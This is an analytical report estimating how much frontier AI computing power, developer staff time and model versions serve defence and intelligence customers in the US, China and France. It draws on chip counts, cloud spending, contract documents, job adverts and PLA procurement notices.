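The El Capitan row uses Epoch AI's data. For the other systems, chip counts come from announcements by their owners and suppliers, and conversions use Epoch AI's figures for similar chips.

| System and site | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 35 MW | Nuclear weapons, classified | Running since November 2024 |
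| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia GH200 | 2,600 | 2–4 MW | Weapons and other security research, classified | Running since 2024 |
| Blueback, US Navy | 128 AMD MI300A | 130 | Under 1 MW for its AI chips | Military research | Announced in 2024 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23,000–25,000 | 20–24 MW | Open science | Announced in October 2025 for early 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 230,000–250,000 | 200–240 MW | Open science | Announced in October 2025 |

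Livermore uses the El Capitan supercomputer to check, without test explosions, that US nuclear weapons still work. This is defence work, but most of it is physics simulation that involves no frontier model. Venado is far smaller but matters more here, because Los Alamos has used it to run OpenAI's models for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has published what share of Venado's computing power those models use.

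The Argonne systems would be much larger than either. Argonne is a civilian laboratory whose computers mainly serve open research in fields such as energy and materials, so its two systems don't belong in a lower bound for defence. Counting both as defence would make the total six or seven times too large. Solstice is also a joint project with Nvidia and Oracle, so it isn't a purely public machine.

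The Energy Department has also announced two AMD systems, Lux (planned for 2026) and Discovery (planned for 2028), for Oak Ridge, another civilian laboratory. Los Alamos is to get two more Nvidia systems, Mission for classified weapons work, with a target date of 2027, and Vision for open research. An accurate count of government AI computers in 2028 will therefore need to separate systems by purpose even within one laboratory.

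Blueback is typical of the Pentagon's known research supercomputers, which use mostly general-purpose processors and few AI chips. The intelligence agencies' computers are harder to assess. The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah has a reported power capacity of about 65 megawatts. If the agency filled the site with the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, it would hold about 76,000 H100-equivalents. The real number is probably much lower, because the agency built the site to store and search data, years before large language models existed.

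### The government's share of all AI chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI. The three defence systems in the table total about 46,700:

**46,700 ÷ 20 million = 0.23%**

**46,700 ÷ 16 million = 0.29%**

The second figure is fairer because it counts only running machines on both sides of the comparison. Adding a Utah site full of AI chips would raise it to 0.8%. Other secret government computers could push the share higher still, but a site large enough to change the result much would need a lot of electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide.

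The three systems make up a slightly larger share of the American total than of the world total. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Applied to the world total of 20 million, that share is 14.4 million, and the three systems are 0.3% of the American figure.

If the worldwide total grows 2.6-fold during 2026, it will reach 52 million by December, and the same three systems will account for 0.09% of all chips sold. Solstice and Equinox together would add about 0.5 percentage points to that share, nearly all of it for civilian science.

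### How companies overtook governments

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia chips. Pilz and colleagues searched news, company announcements and supercomputer rankings for systems that had opened since then, including in 2019. They found about 500 that had AI chips and, when they opened, at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful system at the time.

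Companies' share of the computing power in these systems rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The leading private systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to 390-fold growth for the private systems and 47-fold for the public ones.

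Spending explains much of the difference. xAI's first Colossus had hardware worth about $7 billion, while El Capitan cost about $600 million. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, whereas a large technology company may build dozens to serve millions of users.

The 15% is a poor estimate of the defence share. It includes universities, civilian laboratories and other countries' governments. It is also probably too high as a measure of public ownership, because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and covers government systems better than private ones. Suppose it contains every public system, and everything missing belongs to companies:

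**15% × 10% = 1.5%**

**15% × 20% = 3%**

The public share in March 2025 was therefore between 1.5% and 15%, probably in the lower half of that range. Secret government computers would raise it slightly.

More recent data on the largest owners continue the trend. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These shares are based on chip sales rather than known sites, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier series. The other 29% is not a measure of the public share, because it belongs largely to smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms. Epoch AI has no government category and puts US national laboratories under "Other".

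Ownership figures can understate government use of AI, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. A chip in a top-secret Amazon data centre, for example, counts as Amazon's. Some of the shift towards company ownership may therefore reflect governments renting computing power they would once have bought.

### Rented capacity in secret and top-secret clouds

In 2014 Amazon opened a top-secret cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) for the intelligence agencies. It added a region for Secret data in 2017 and a second top-secret one in 2021. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also offer classified clouds. None of the four companies publishes how many AI chips its classified clouds contain.

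Spending gives a rough indication of how much computing power defence and intelligence use. The intelligence agencies' two known cloud programmes could be worth $2.3 billion to $7 billion a year, and the Pentagon's main cloud contract has produced orders of about $1.3 billion a year. Together they total $3.6 billion to $8.3 billion a year. The high figure depends heavily on contract ceilings, and the Pentagon's orders include unclassified work.

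The next step is a price for computing power, which OpenAI's spending can supply. The company committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies about $17 billion in 2025. OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1,743,000 over that year, or about 1.06 million on average:

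**$17 billion ÷ 1.06 million = about $16,000 per H100-equivalent per year**

What part of the cloud spending pays for frontier models is a guess, so this table tries 2%, 10% and 30%:

| Part spent on frontier models | Spending per year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $72 million–$166 million | 4,500–10,000 |
| 10% | $360 million–$830 million | 22,500–52,000 |
| 30% | $1.1 billion–$2.5 billion | 67,500–156,000 |

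In the table's middle row, the rented capacity is about as large as El Capitan. It would matter more for frontier AI because all of it would be running frontier models. The table probably overstates the number of chips for a given level of spending, because OpenAI buys in bulk, while a classified data centre needs a secure building, separate networks and approved American staff. If these requirements doubled the price, the same spending would provide half as many chips.

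### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is 37 times El Capitan's power and more than any AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking could draw in November 2026. Amazon planned to start construction in 2026, so little of this capacity can have been running by the end of that year, and the announcement alone does not raise a lower bound.

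The budget, about $38 million per megawatt, suggests that Amazon means to fill most of the space with AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a site used only for AI, cost $35.8 billion, which is about the same per megawatt. A building full of storage and ordinary servers would normally cost much less per megawatt. But the budget is an "up to" figure, so Amazon could spend less, and the company may have counted costs that Epoch AI leaves out.

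With chips like those at Colossus 2, 1.3 gigawatts would provide about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as OpenAI used for everything in December 2025. Comparing a plan for the late 2020s with a total from 2025 is misleading, though. OpenAI got about 917 H100-equivalents from each megawatt in 2025, and at that rate the five largest frontier developers needed about 6.7 gigawatts between them. If their power use doubles every year, it will reach 53 gigawatts by the end of 2028:

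**1.3 gigawatts ÷ 53 gigawatts = 2.4%**

If it only triples over the three years, to 20 gigawatts, Amazon's project would equal 6.5% of it.

Both percentages assume that Amazon finishes the whole project by then, and that defence and intelligence agencies use all of its capacity for frontier models. But the plan covers GovCloud, an unclassified service for civilian agencies, state governments and contractors, as well as Amazon's secret and top-secret regions. If Amazon finished the project but only half of the capacity ran frontier models for defence and intelligence, the first percentage would fall to 1.2%.

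The project isn't unusually large by commercial standards. Each of the five largest data centres that Epoch AI expects by 2028 would have more power, from Colossus 2 at 1,531 megawatts to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 2,263 megawatts.

### Separate shares for running and training models

The denominator here is the computing power that frontier developers use, which is much less than the world total. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents for five developers:

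| Developer | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The low ends of the five estimates add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million. This range is cautious, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by that much.

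In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and about half for running models for users. If the other four did the same, each half came to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 2.1 million to 4.4 million.

For running models, the central case takes the middle row of the spending table and adds the whole of Venado:

**25,100 ÷ 3.06 million = 0.8%**

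**54,600 ÷ 3.06 million = 1.8%**

The low case divides the smallest number in the table, 4,500, by the largest denominator, which gives 0.1%. The high case adds Venado to 156,000 and divides by the smallest denominator, which gives 7.4%. Unclassified use on GenAI.mil would barely change any of these results. These are wide shares because most of the chips belong to cloud companies. They also measure capacity, so the share of actual use could well be lower.

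One way to measure the share of training is to count only work done specifically for defence and intelligence, such as tuning a government-only model. No developer publishes how much computing power this takes. If, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX each used 10,000 H100-equivalents on such work for three months a year, that would equal 10,000 in total running all year, or 0.3% of the five developers' research and training computing power. If each used 1,000 for one month a year, the share would be about 0.01%.

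If customers instead share all research and training in proportion to use, the training share equals the share for running models:

| Activity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | 0.1% | 0.8–1.8% | 7.4% |
| Training done only for defence and intelligence | 0% | 0.01–0.3% | 2.1% |
| Training divided by use | 0.1% | 0.8–1.8% | 7.4% |

The 2.1% figure assumes that Livermore uses all of El Capitan to train a frontier model and that the developers' total is at the bottom of its range. Nothing suggests that Livermore has used the machine this way, but it was technically possible when El Capitan was new. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest known training runs required about a tenth of the performance of the largest private systems. El Capitan had 22% of the performance of Colossus in March 2025, which was enough for such a run. It would have 4% of the performance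 of Colossus 2, less than half of what the same rule requires.

Combining the central cases puts the defence and intelligence share of the developers' total computing power at 0.4% to 1.1% if training counts only when it is done for defence, and 0.8% to 1.8% if training is divided among customers. The weakest assumption in both estimates is that a tenth of cloud spending goes to frontier models. Doubling that fraction would nearly double the share for running models, whereas any plausible correction to the count of government supercomputers would change that share far less.

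These estimates are for December 2025. The central share for running models would fall to between 0.3% and 0.6% if the developers' computing power tripled in 2026, as OpenAI's budget was due to do, while agencies' spending and the price of computing stayed the same. If computing became cheaper, the share would fall less, because agencies could rent more chips with the same budget.

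## OpenAI's classified deployment: counting staff and model versions

Companies rarely publish how their employees divide their time, or how a government version of a model differs from the public one. OpenAI is the best-documented case for both, because The Intercept obtained the contract amendment that extended its Pentagon work to classified networks. Defence and intelligence work may take 0.4% to 3.5% of OpenAI's staff time, though this range depends on assumed team sizes. The share of model versions is even harder to estimate, because it varies several-fold depending on what counts as a version.

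### What the February amendment provides

The amendment is dated 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Under it, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help government employees install and use the company's system. According to the text The Intercept obtained, these engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings". These settings include combatant commands, which run US operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyberspace, and the forces under them. As The Intercept describes it, the clause sets no number of engineers.

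The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight". It may cover who monitors the military's use of the model, which would matter for a staff estimate because monitoring takes people. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the comparison proves little.

OpenAI says it runs the models only on cloud servers, not on devices such as drones, and operates its own "safety stack", the filters and monitoring that surround a model. It also says that engineers with security clearances help the government on site and that cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", which could mean anything from reviewing the system every day to answering an occasional call. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government wouldn't force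 the company to make its model do a task it had refused.

The agreement doesn't cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Altman said that serving agencies such as the National Security Agency would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* points out that OpenAI was already training staff at US Cyber Command under a separate $3.5 million contract. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so that contract doesn't contradict Altman. But an estimate based only on the February amendment would miss the people who do the training.

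It would also miss work done through other companies. OpenAI joined a team led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition in a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Any OpenAI employees who support that team belong in the wide share.

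### Headcount and job advertisements

Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it hired steadily toward that target, it had about 6,500 at the start of September. Neither OpenAI's account of the February agreement nor the Pentagon's announcements give the number of cleared staff.

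OpenAI's job advert *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* is for engineers who help customers install models, and it describes working directly with "defense, intelligence, and federal stakeholders". It lists an active TS/SCI clearance, which covers top-secret material and intelligence restricted to approved people. The job involves three office days a week and up to 50% travel, so an engineer who is "embedded" with a customer may not be there permanently. The engineers also pass what they learn to OpenAI's research and product teams, which gives government customers some influence on models that everyone uses.

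OpenAI's job listing *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* is for someone to run security for classified programmes. Applicants need top-secret eligibility and a recent polygraph test. The manager would deal with intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and help build the security function, which suggests OpenAI expected its classified work to grow.

OpenAI listed 781 open jobs in about September 2026. At least eight of its adverts describe work for government customers, including two for support engineers outside the government team. If all eight were open at once, they made up 1.0% of the list. Only two, for the security manager and the national-security sales director, are clearly for defence and intelligence work alone, and they made up 0.3%.

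These percentages are weak evidence of the staff share. One advert can lead to several hires, and there may well be more than eight relevant adverts. Companies also advertise most for the teams they want to expand, so a small but growing government team could have a larger share of the adverts than of the employees.

### A low and a high count

The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to show what a small and a large operation might look like. "Full-time equivalents" are the number of people multiplied by the share of their time spent on defence and intelligence.

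| Group | Low: people × time | Low: full-time equivalents | High: people × time | High: full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers placed with commands and agencies | 10 × 80% | 8 | 60 × 100% | 60 |
| Engineers who build and run military versions | 10 × 50% | 5 | 60 × 75% | 45 |
| Government sales, support and training | 20 × 30% | 6 | 150 × 60% | 90 |
| Security staff for classified work | 5 × 100% | 5 | 25 × 100% | 25 |
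| Cleared safety researchers | 5 × 10% | 0.5 | 20 × 25% | 5 |
| Total | 50 people | 24.5 | 315 people | 225 |

With 6,500 employees, the shares are:

**24.5 ÷ 6,500 = 0.4%**

**225 ÷ 6,500 = 3.5%**

Dividing the low count by the 8,000 employees OpenAI plans to have, and the high count by the 4,500 it had in March, widens the range to 0.3% to 5%. The 5% figure is a little unfair because it compares a large government operation with the company's size before much of that operation existed.

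As a rough check, the low count of 24.5 staff is within the range that known Pentagon funding could pay for. The Pentagon is known to have committed about $4.5 million a year to OpenAI under the 2025 agreement and the Cyber Command contract. The engineer's advert offers $145,800 to $280,000 a year plus shares, so that money would pay the salaries of 16 to 31 such engineers, with nothing left for computing or other costs.

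The high count would cost between $33 million and $63 million a year in salaries, at least seven times the known commitments. It could still be right, because some payments may be secret or OpenAI may be running the team at a loss. But the known commitments and the adverts both fit a share of around 1% or less better than 3.5%.

### Why a clearance is a poor guide to someone's job

A simpler method would be to divide the number of cleared employees at OpenAI by its headcount, but that would probably overstate the share. In the high case above, 315 people, or 4.8% of the company, do some defence work, but that work takes up only 3.5% of total staff time. In the low case, counting people instead of time doubles the share.

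A clearance lets someone see secret material if their work requires it. A safety researcher might hold one to investigate a few incidents a year and otherwise work on ordinary models. Some people will have brought one from a previous job. Civilian bodies can also require clearances, so a cleared engineer's main customer could be an energy research programme with no weapons work.

The size of the government team is also a poor proxy for the number of defence workers. According to OpenAI's job listing *Head of Technical Success, Government*, the team serves federal, state, local and foreign public bodies as well as defence and national-security organisations. OpenAI strongly prefers, but does not require, that the person leading the team's technical work have a clearance.

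Counting clearances can also miss people who do defence work. An engineer might work full time on the military's version of ChatGPT without a clearance, because it handles sensitive but unclassified data. The staff share includes such engineers in full and excludes cleared employees who did no defence work that year.

### Government-only models and products

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and changing them can change how the model behaves in any situation. A developer can also keep the same weights and change the instructions and filters around the model, the servers it runs on, or only the user interface. A product's name doesn't show which of these changes the developer made.

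The evidence for a separate model is strongest for Anthropic's Claude Gov. Anthropic announced it in June 2025 as a set of models built for national-security customers, and said they refused less often when given classified material and handled intelligence documents and important foreign languages better. Such differences usually come from extra training, so the weights were probably different.

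ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025, is mainly a different way of hosting ChatGPT, which agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud. Accounts of ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, are less consistent. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a "custom version" that runs in a government cloud and keeps military data from being used to train public models. But Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails.

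Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI put the same model on separate servers. A defence official similarly told Nextgov that the Pentagon needed an environment separate from the commercial model because of the sensitive data (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The features also differ. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon planned to add more features over time, according to Vincent.

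Albergotti reported that Google and xAI went further than OpenAI by removing some model-level restrictions for the Pentagon. OpenAI has also accused unnamed rivals of reducing their guardrails for national-security customers, although it had a commercial reason to say so. It is unclear from either account whether the companies retrained their models or just changed the settings. Starshield AI, a SpaceX brand, supplies the Pentagon's version of Grok as Grok for Government, according to Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (2026).

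| Product | Date | Hosting | Refusals | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | Introduced January 2025 | Agency's own Microsoft cloud | No known change | No known change |
| Claude Gov | Announced June 2025 | Classified networks | Fewer for classified material | Probably different |
| Gemini for Government | On GenAI.mil since 9 December 2025 | Secure, for unclassified data | Some restrictions removed | Unknown |
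| OpenAI's classified deployment | Agreed 27 February 2026 | Classified cloud | OpenAI keeps its own safeguards | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Mil | On GenAI.mil since 31 August 2026 | Secure, for unclassified data | Standard guardrails, as of February 2026 | No known change |
| Grok for Government | On GenAI.mil since 31 August 2026 | Secure, for unclassified data | Some restrictions removed | Unknown |

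The list may be incomplete, because a model specialised for national security could exist on a classified network without a public name. OpenAI offered customers such models when it started its government programme in 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just signed a huge deal with the US government*.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One document in The Intercept's collection bears directly on whether OpenAI made a different model for the military. The Intercept reported that an updated contract, numbered P00003, calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the fraction of requests that a model declines. Hypothetically, the public model might refuse 6% of military requests and a special version 0.5%.

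OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final contract contains no such provision. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day, but it doesn't show which wording OpenAI accepted. The government lawyer's short-lived confirmation of the document doesn't settle that either. Albergotti reported that OpenAI had kept its standard guardrails on 11 February, seven months before the dispute over the documents became public, so OpenAI can't have supplied that account in response to the later coverage. But his report concerned GenAI.mil, and OpenAI could have treated a classified version differently.

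The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a version in early 2026, but they don't show that OpenAI built one, so they don't raise a lower bound for government-only models.

### How the definition changes the share of versions

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI offer 20 public models between them. The real number changes often and depends on whether small and old models count. The table adds the government products above under four definitions:

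| What counts as a separate version | Government versions | Share of all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights, proven or probable | 1 (Claude Gov) | 1 ÷ 21 = 4.8% |
| Different weights or refusal behaviour | 3 (plus Gemini and Grok for Government) | 3 ÷ 23 = 13% |
| A separate product name | 5 (plus ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Mil) | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% |
| Separate hosting | 6 (plus OpenAI's classified deployment) | 6 ÷ 26 = 23% |

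The share rises almost fivefold without anyone training another model. If OpenAI has five public models, the share for OpenAI alone rises from zero when only a known change in weights or refusals counts to 38% (3 of 8) when separate hosting is enough.

The last row of the table also applies different counting rules to government and public versions. If a copy on government servers counts as a version, so should each copy of a public model on another company's cloud. If all 20 public models are available both from their developer and on one outside cloud, there are 40 public versions, and the government share falls from 23% to 6 ÷ 46, or 13%.

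Civilian agencies can use three of the six products (ChatGPT Gov, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government), which leaves three specifically for defence or national security. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, and an analyst who drops Claude Gov for that reason gets a share of zero in the first row.

A definition based on weights or refusal behaviour is the most useful for judging how far government work shapes the models. It is also the hardest to apply from outside, because developers disclose product names and hosting arrangements much more readily than changes to a model.

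### The delay before models reach secure networks

Government users may get a model long after the public does, which affects how to interpret a count of versions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about 14 months later, in May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put it on a top-secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and in November it announced with Palantir and Amazon that defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3.5 family on a network for Secret data. That delay was shorter, at less than five months, but the two cases involve different classification levels.

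If a hypothetical developer releases a new model every four months, a 14-month delay leaves classified users three models behind, while a five-month delay leaves them one behind. The date of OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon isn't enough to add it to these cases, because signing a contract doesn't make a model available on a classified network.

Even unclassified approval can be slow. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February 2026, and Nextgov reported that an OpenAI official expected it to arrive in early July. It went live as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Grok took longer. The Pentagon had planned to add it in "early 2026", according to an article republished by the military's Joint Tactical Networking Center, but it arrived on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. These delays are measured from an announcement or a plan, so they can't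 be compared directly with the delays for GPT-4 and Claude.

A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing for classified deployment is "arduous". Staff must find computing power, set rules for each kind of user, gather the data the model will need and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Pentagon's network agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Breaking Defense says approval for Secret and top-secret data is much harder to get.

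Some of this work has to be done only once. After a company has an approved environment, replacing the model with a newer one may take much less time, so the delay for the first product is probably a poor predictor of the delay for the second.

A model can also be approved for classified use when the product built on it isn't. In February 2026, Albergotti reported that Claude was cleared for top-secret use and ChatGPT wasn't. But Microsoft already had approval to offer OpenAI's models at that level through its cloud. A search for ChatGPT on top-secret networks would therefore have found nothing, even if intelligence officers were using the model behind it.

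### Access before public release

Governments can also get access to a model before it goes on sale. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) discusses the order and reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

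Neither case adds a government-only model under the definition used here, because the developer intends to sell the model to the public or later does so. Early access needs its own measure:

**early-access share = models the government could use before release ÷ all models released**

Suppose Halden releases four models in a year and gives the government each one 30 days early. Its early-access share is 100%. But if each model then stays on sale for a year, the government is the only customer with access for 30 of 395 days, or 7.6% of the time. The share of staff and computing power involved might be smaller still if a few officials spend those 30 days running tests.

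The purpose of early access also matters, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is quite different from using it to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. The National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos before the model's public release may have been closer to the second. The executive order's framework covers the whole US government, so counting all access under it as defence or intelligence activity would be wrong without knowing which agencies take part.

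GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. A government may ask a company to limit a release because it wants to use the model first, or because it worries about what other people could do with it. Only exclusive or earlier use by a defence or intelligence body would count towards a defence share of early access. The request to OpenAI does show that the government can influence when a public model reaches its customers, even if the government buys no copies and OpenAI doesn't change the model.

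The 30 days is also a maximum. A developer could provide a model a week before release, or not at all, since the framework is voluntary. Estimating how much early access the government gets would require the date each agency received each model.

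## China and France: estimating shares from tenders and framework agreements

The estimates for American developers rely on company accounts and federal spending records. China has no good public equivalent, so the main evidence is the notices that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post when they want to buy something or have chosen a supplier. These notices contain a fair amount of information about which models the PLA wants, but very little about developers' revenue. France has announced an agreement with its leading developer, Mistral, but has not published the price, so the agreement's share of Mistral's revenue can be estimated only roughly, by guessing the price.

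### Chinese military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024

The most detailed public study is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers sorted the notices with Chinese keywords and an OpenAI model, and a person resolved disagreements between the two.

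The definition of AI was broad, covering drones, virtual-reality trainers, data processing and specialised chips as well as language models. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 included a contract value, and these came to $535.5 million. If the rest were worth the same on average, the total was about $732 million, or $366 million a year.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study sorts the 338 that won two or more into three groups:

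| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

"Nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership, won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the known contract value. The $200 million ceiling of each 2025 Pentagon agreement is almost 1,200 times the size of their average contract.

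Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which also trains language models, owned it until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the new owners. At the average value for its group, 20 contracts would be worth $3.4 million, or $1.7 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of iFlytek's annual revenue, which is well over $1 billion. However, the money went to a separate company, and the calculation can't include secret contracts.

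The dataset omits secret contracts, so it understates what the PLA spends on AI. It also overstates spending on language models, because many of the purchases are drones and simulators. The $535.5 million is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on PLA spending on frontier AI.

Counting notices instead of money doesn't help much. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 tenders (invitations to bid) using two keywords that mean "smart" or "intelligent", in a collection of more than 850,000 PLA records going back to 2020. At that collection's average rate, the CSET notices would be about 0.9% of all records from the two years they cover. But Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, put the PLA's procurement platform at around 25,000 notices a day, a total that clearly counts something different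 from Datenna's and would make the share about 0.016%.

The number of AI awards rose by 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%. Their value rose by 12.5%.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in tenders and patents

The CSET data end a month before the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese labs do the same.

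Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools in about six months. Qwen may be more common than that single tender suggests. Developers had built over 100,000 modified versions of it by March 2026, and a search for "Qwen" will miss any that a supplier has renamed.

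The requests cover a wide range of work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract information, write documents and analyse flight paths. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. Other units wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

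A tender is good evidence of what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have received what it asked for, or may have stopped using it after a trial. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. Patents are weaker evidence than tenders. TechCentral, which carried the same investigation, notes that a patent doesn't necessarily describe working technology.

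There is some evidence of actual use. In May 2025 a senior engineer at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC said his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. But Cheung and Lau describe adoption as "nascent". Some Chinese defence researchers have complained that the models sometimes recommend overly aggressive targeting, and that the tests behind the more impressive results were too small.

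### Military use that developers' accounts miss

An army can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers for years without paying the developer, who may not know about it.

Suppose a company called Halden publishes its model's weights. An army runs the model on 5,000 of its own chips, while Halden uses 50,000 chips to serve paying customers. The army's share of Halden's revenue, computing power and staff time is zero, even though it uses a tenth as many chips as Halden uses for those customers. If the army retrains the model for military work, the new version is the army's product, not Halden's.

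A share of the model's total use would capture this:

**military share of use = military use ÷ (use on the developer's computers + use everywhere else)**

If banks, universities and other downloaders run Halden's model on another 45,000 chips, the military share is 5,000 ÷ 100,000, or 5%. In practice, Halden knows only the 50,000 figure, and an outsider may know none of these numbers.

Hardware requests occasionally show military demand for AI. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. OpenAI's spending implies a cost of $16,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, so the 16 chips would provide about $256,000 of computing a year. None of that money would go to DeepSeek or Alibaba for the models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware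 between 2023 and 2026, but they don't think public documents can establish how much of it the PLA uses.

The money tends to go to companies that supply the hardware or build the finished tool. 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars). All of them are for AI hardware, and the company relies mainly on Huawei's processors. These contracts would add nothing to DeepSeek's revenue unless 100 Trust also paid for support or a hosted service. Chinese developers also charge far less than their foreign rivals for high-end products, as Luong notes, so revenue can understate use even when the customer pays.

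Open-weight models from American developers create the same problem. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models and Nvidia those of its Nemotron models, so a military unit anywhere can run them on its own computers. The PLA laboratory's request probably involved a model built on Llama, because the "DeepSeek-70B" listed in it matches one that DeepSeek made by training Llama further.

Unrecorded military use is much less of a problem for the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because their most capable models are closed. An army has to get access through the developer or an authorised cloud company, which usually leaves a contract or an announcement. OpenAI and Google also publish smaller open-weight models. The amount of military use of these models is unknown, and it would be missing from any share calculated from the companies' accounts. Armed forces can also download Meta's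 Llama, so Meta's revenue from them would be a nearly useless guide to how much they use it.

### Whether every large Chinese developer is a national-security channel
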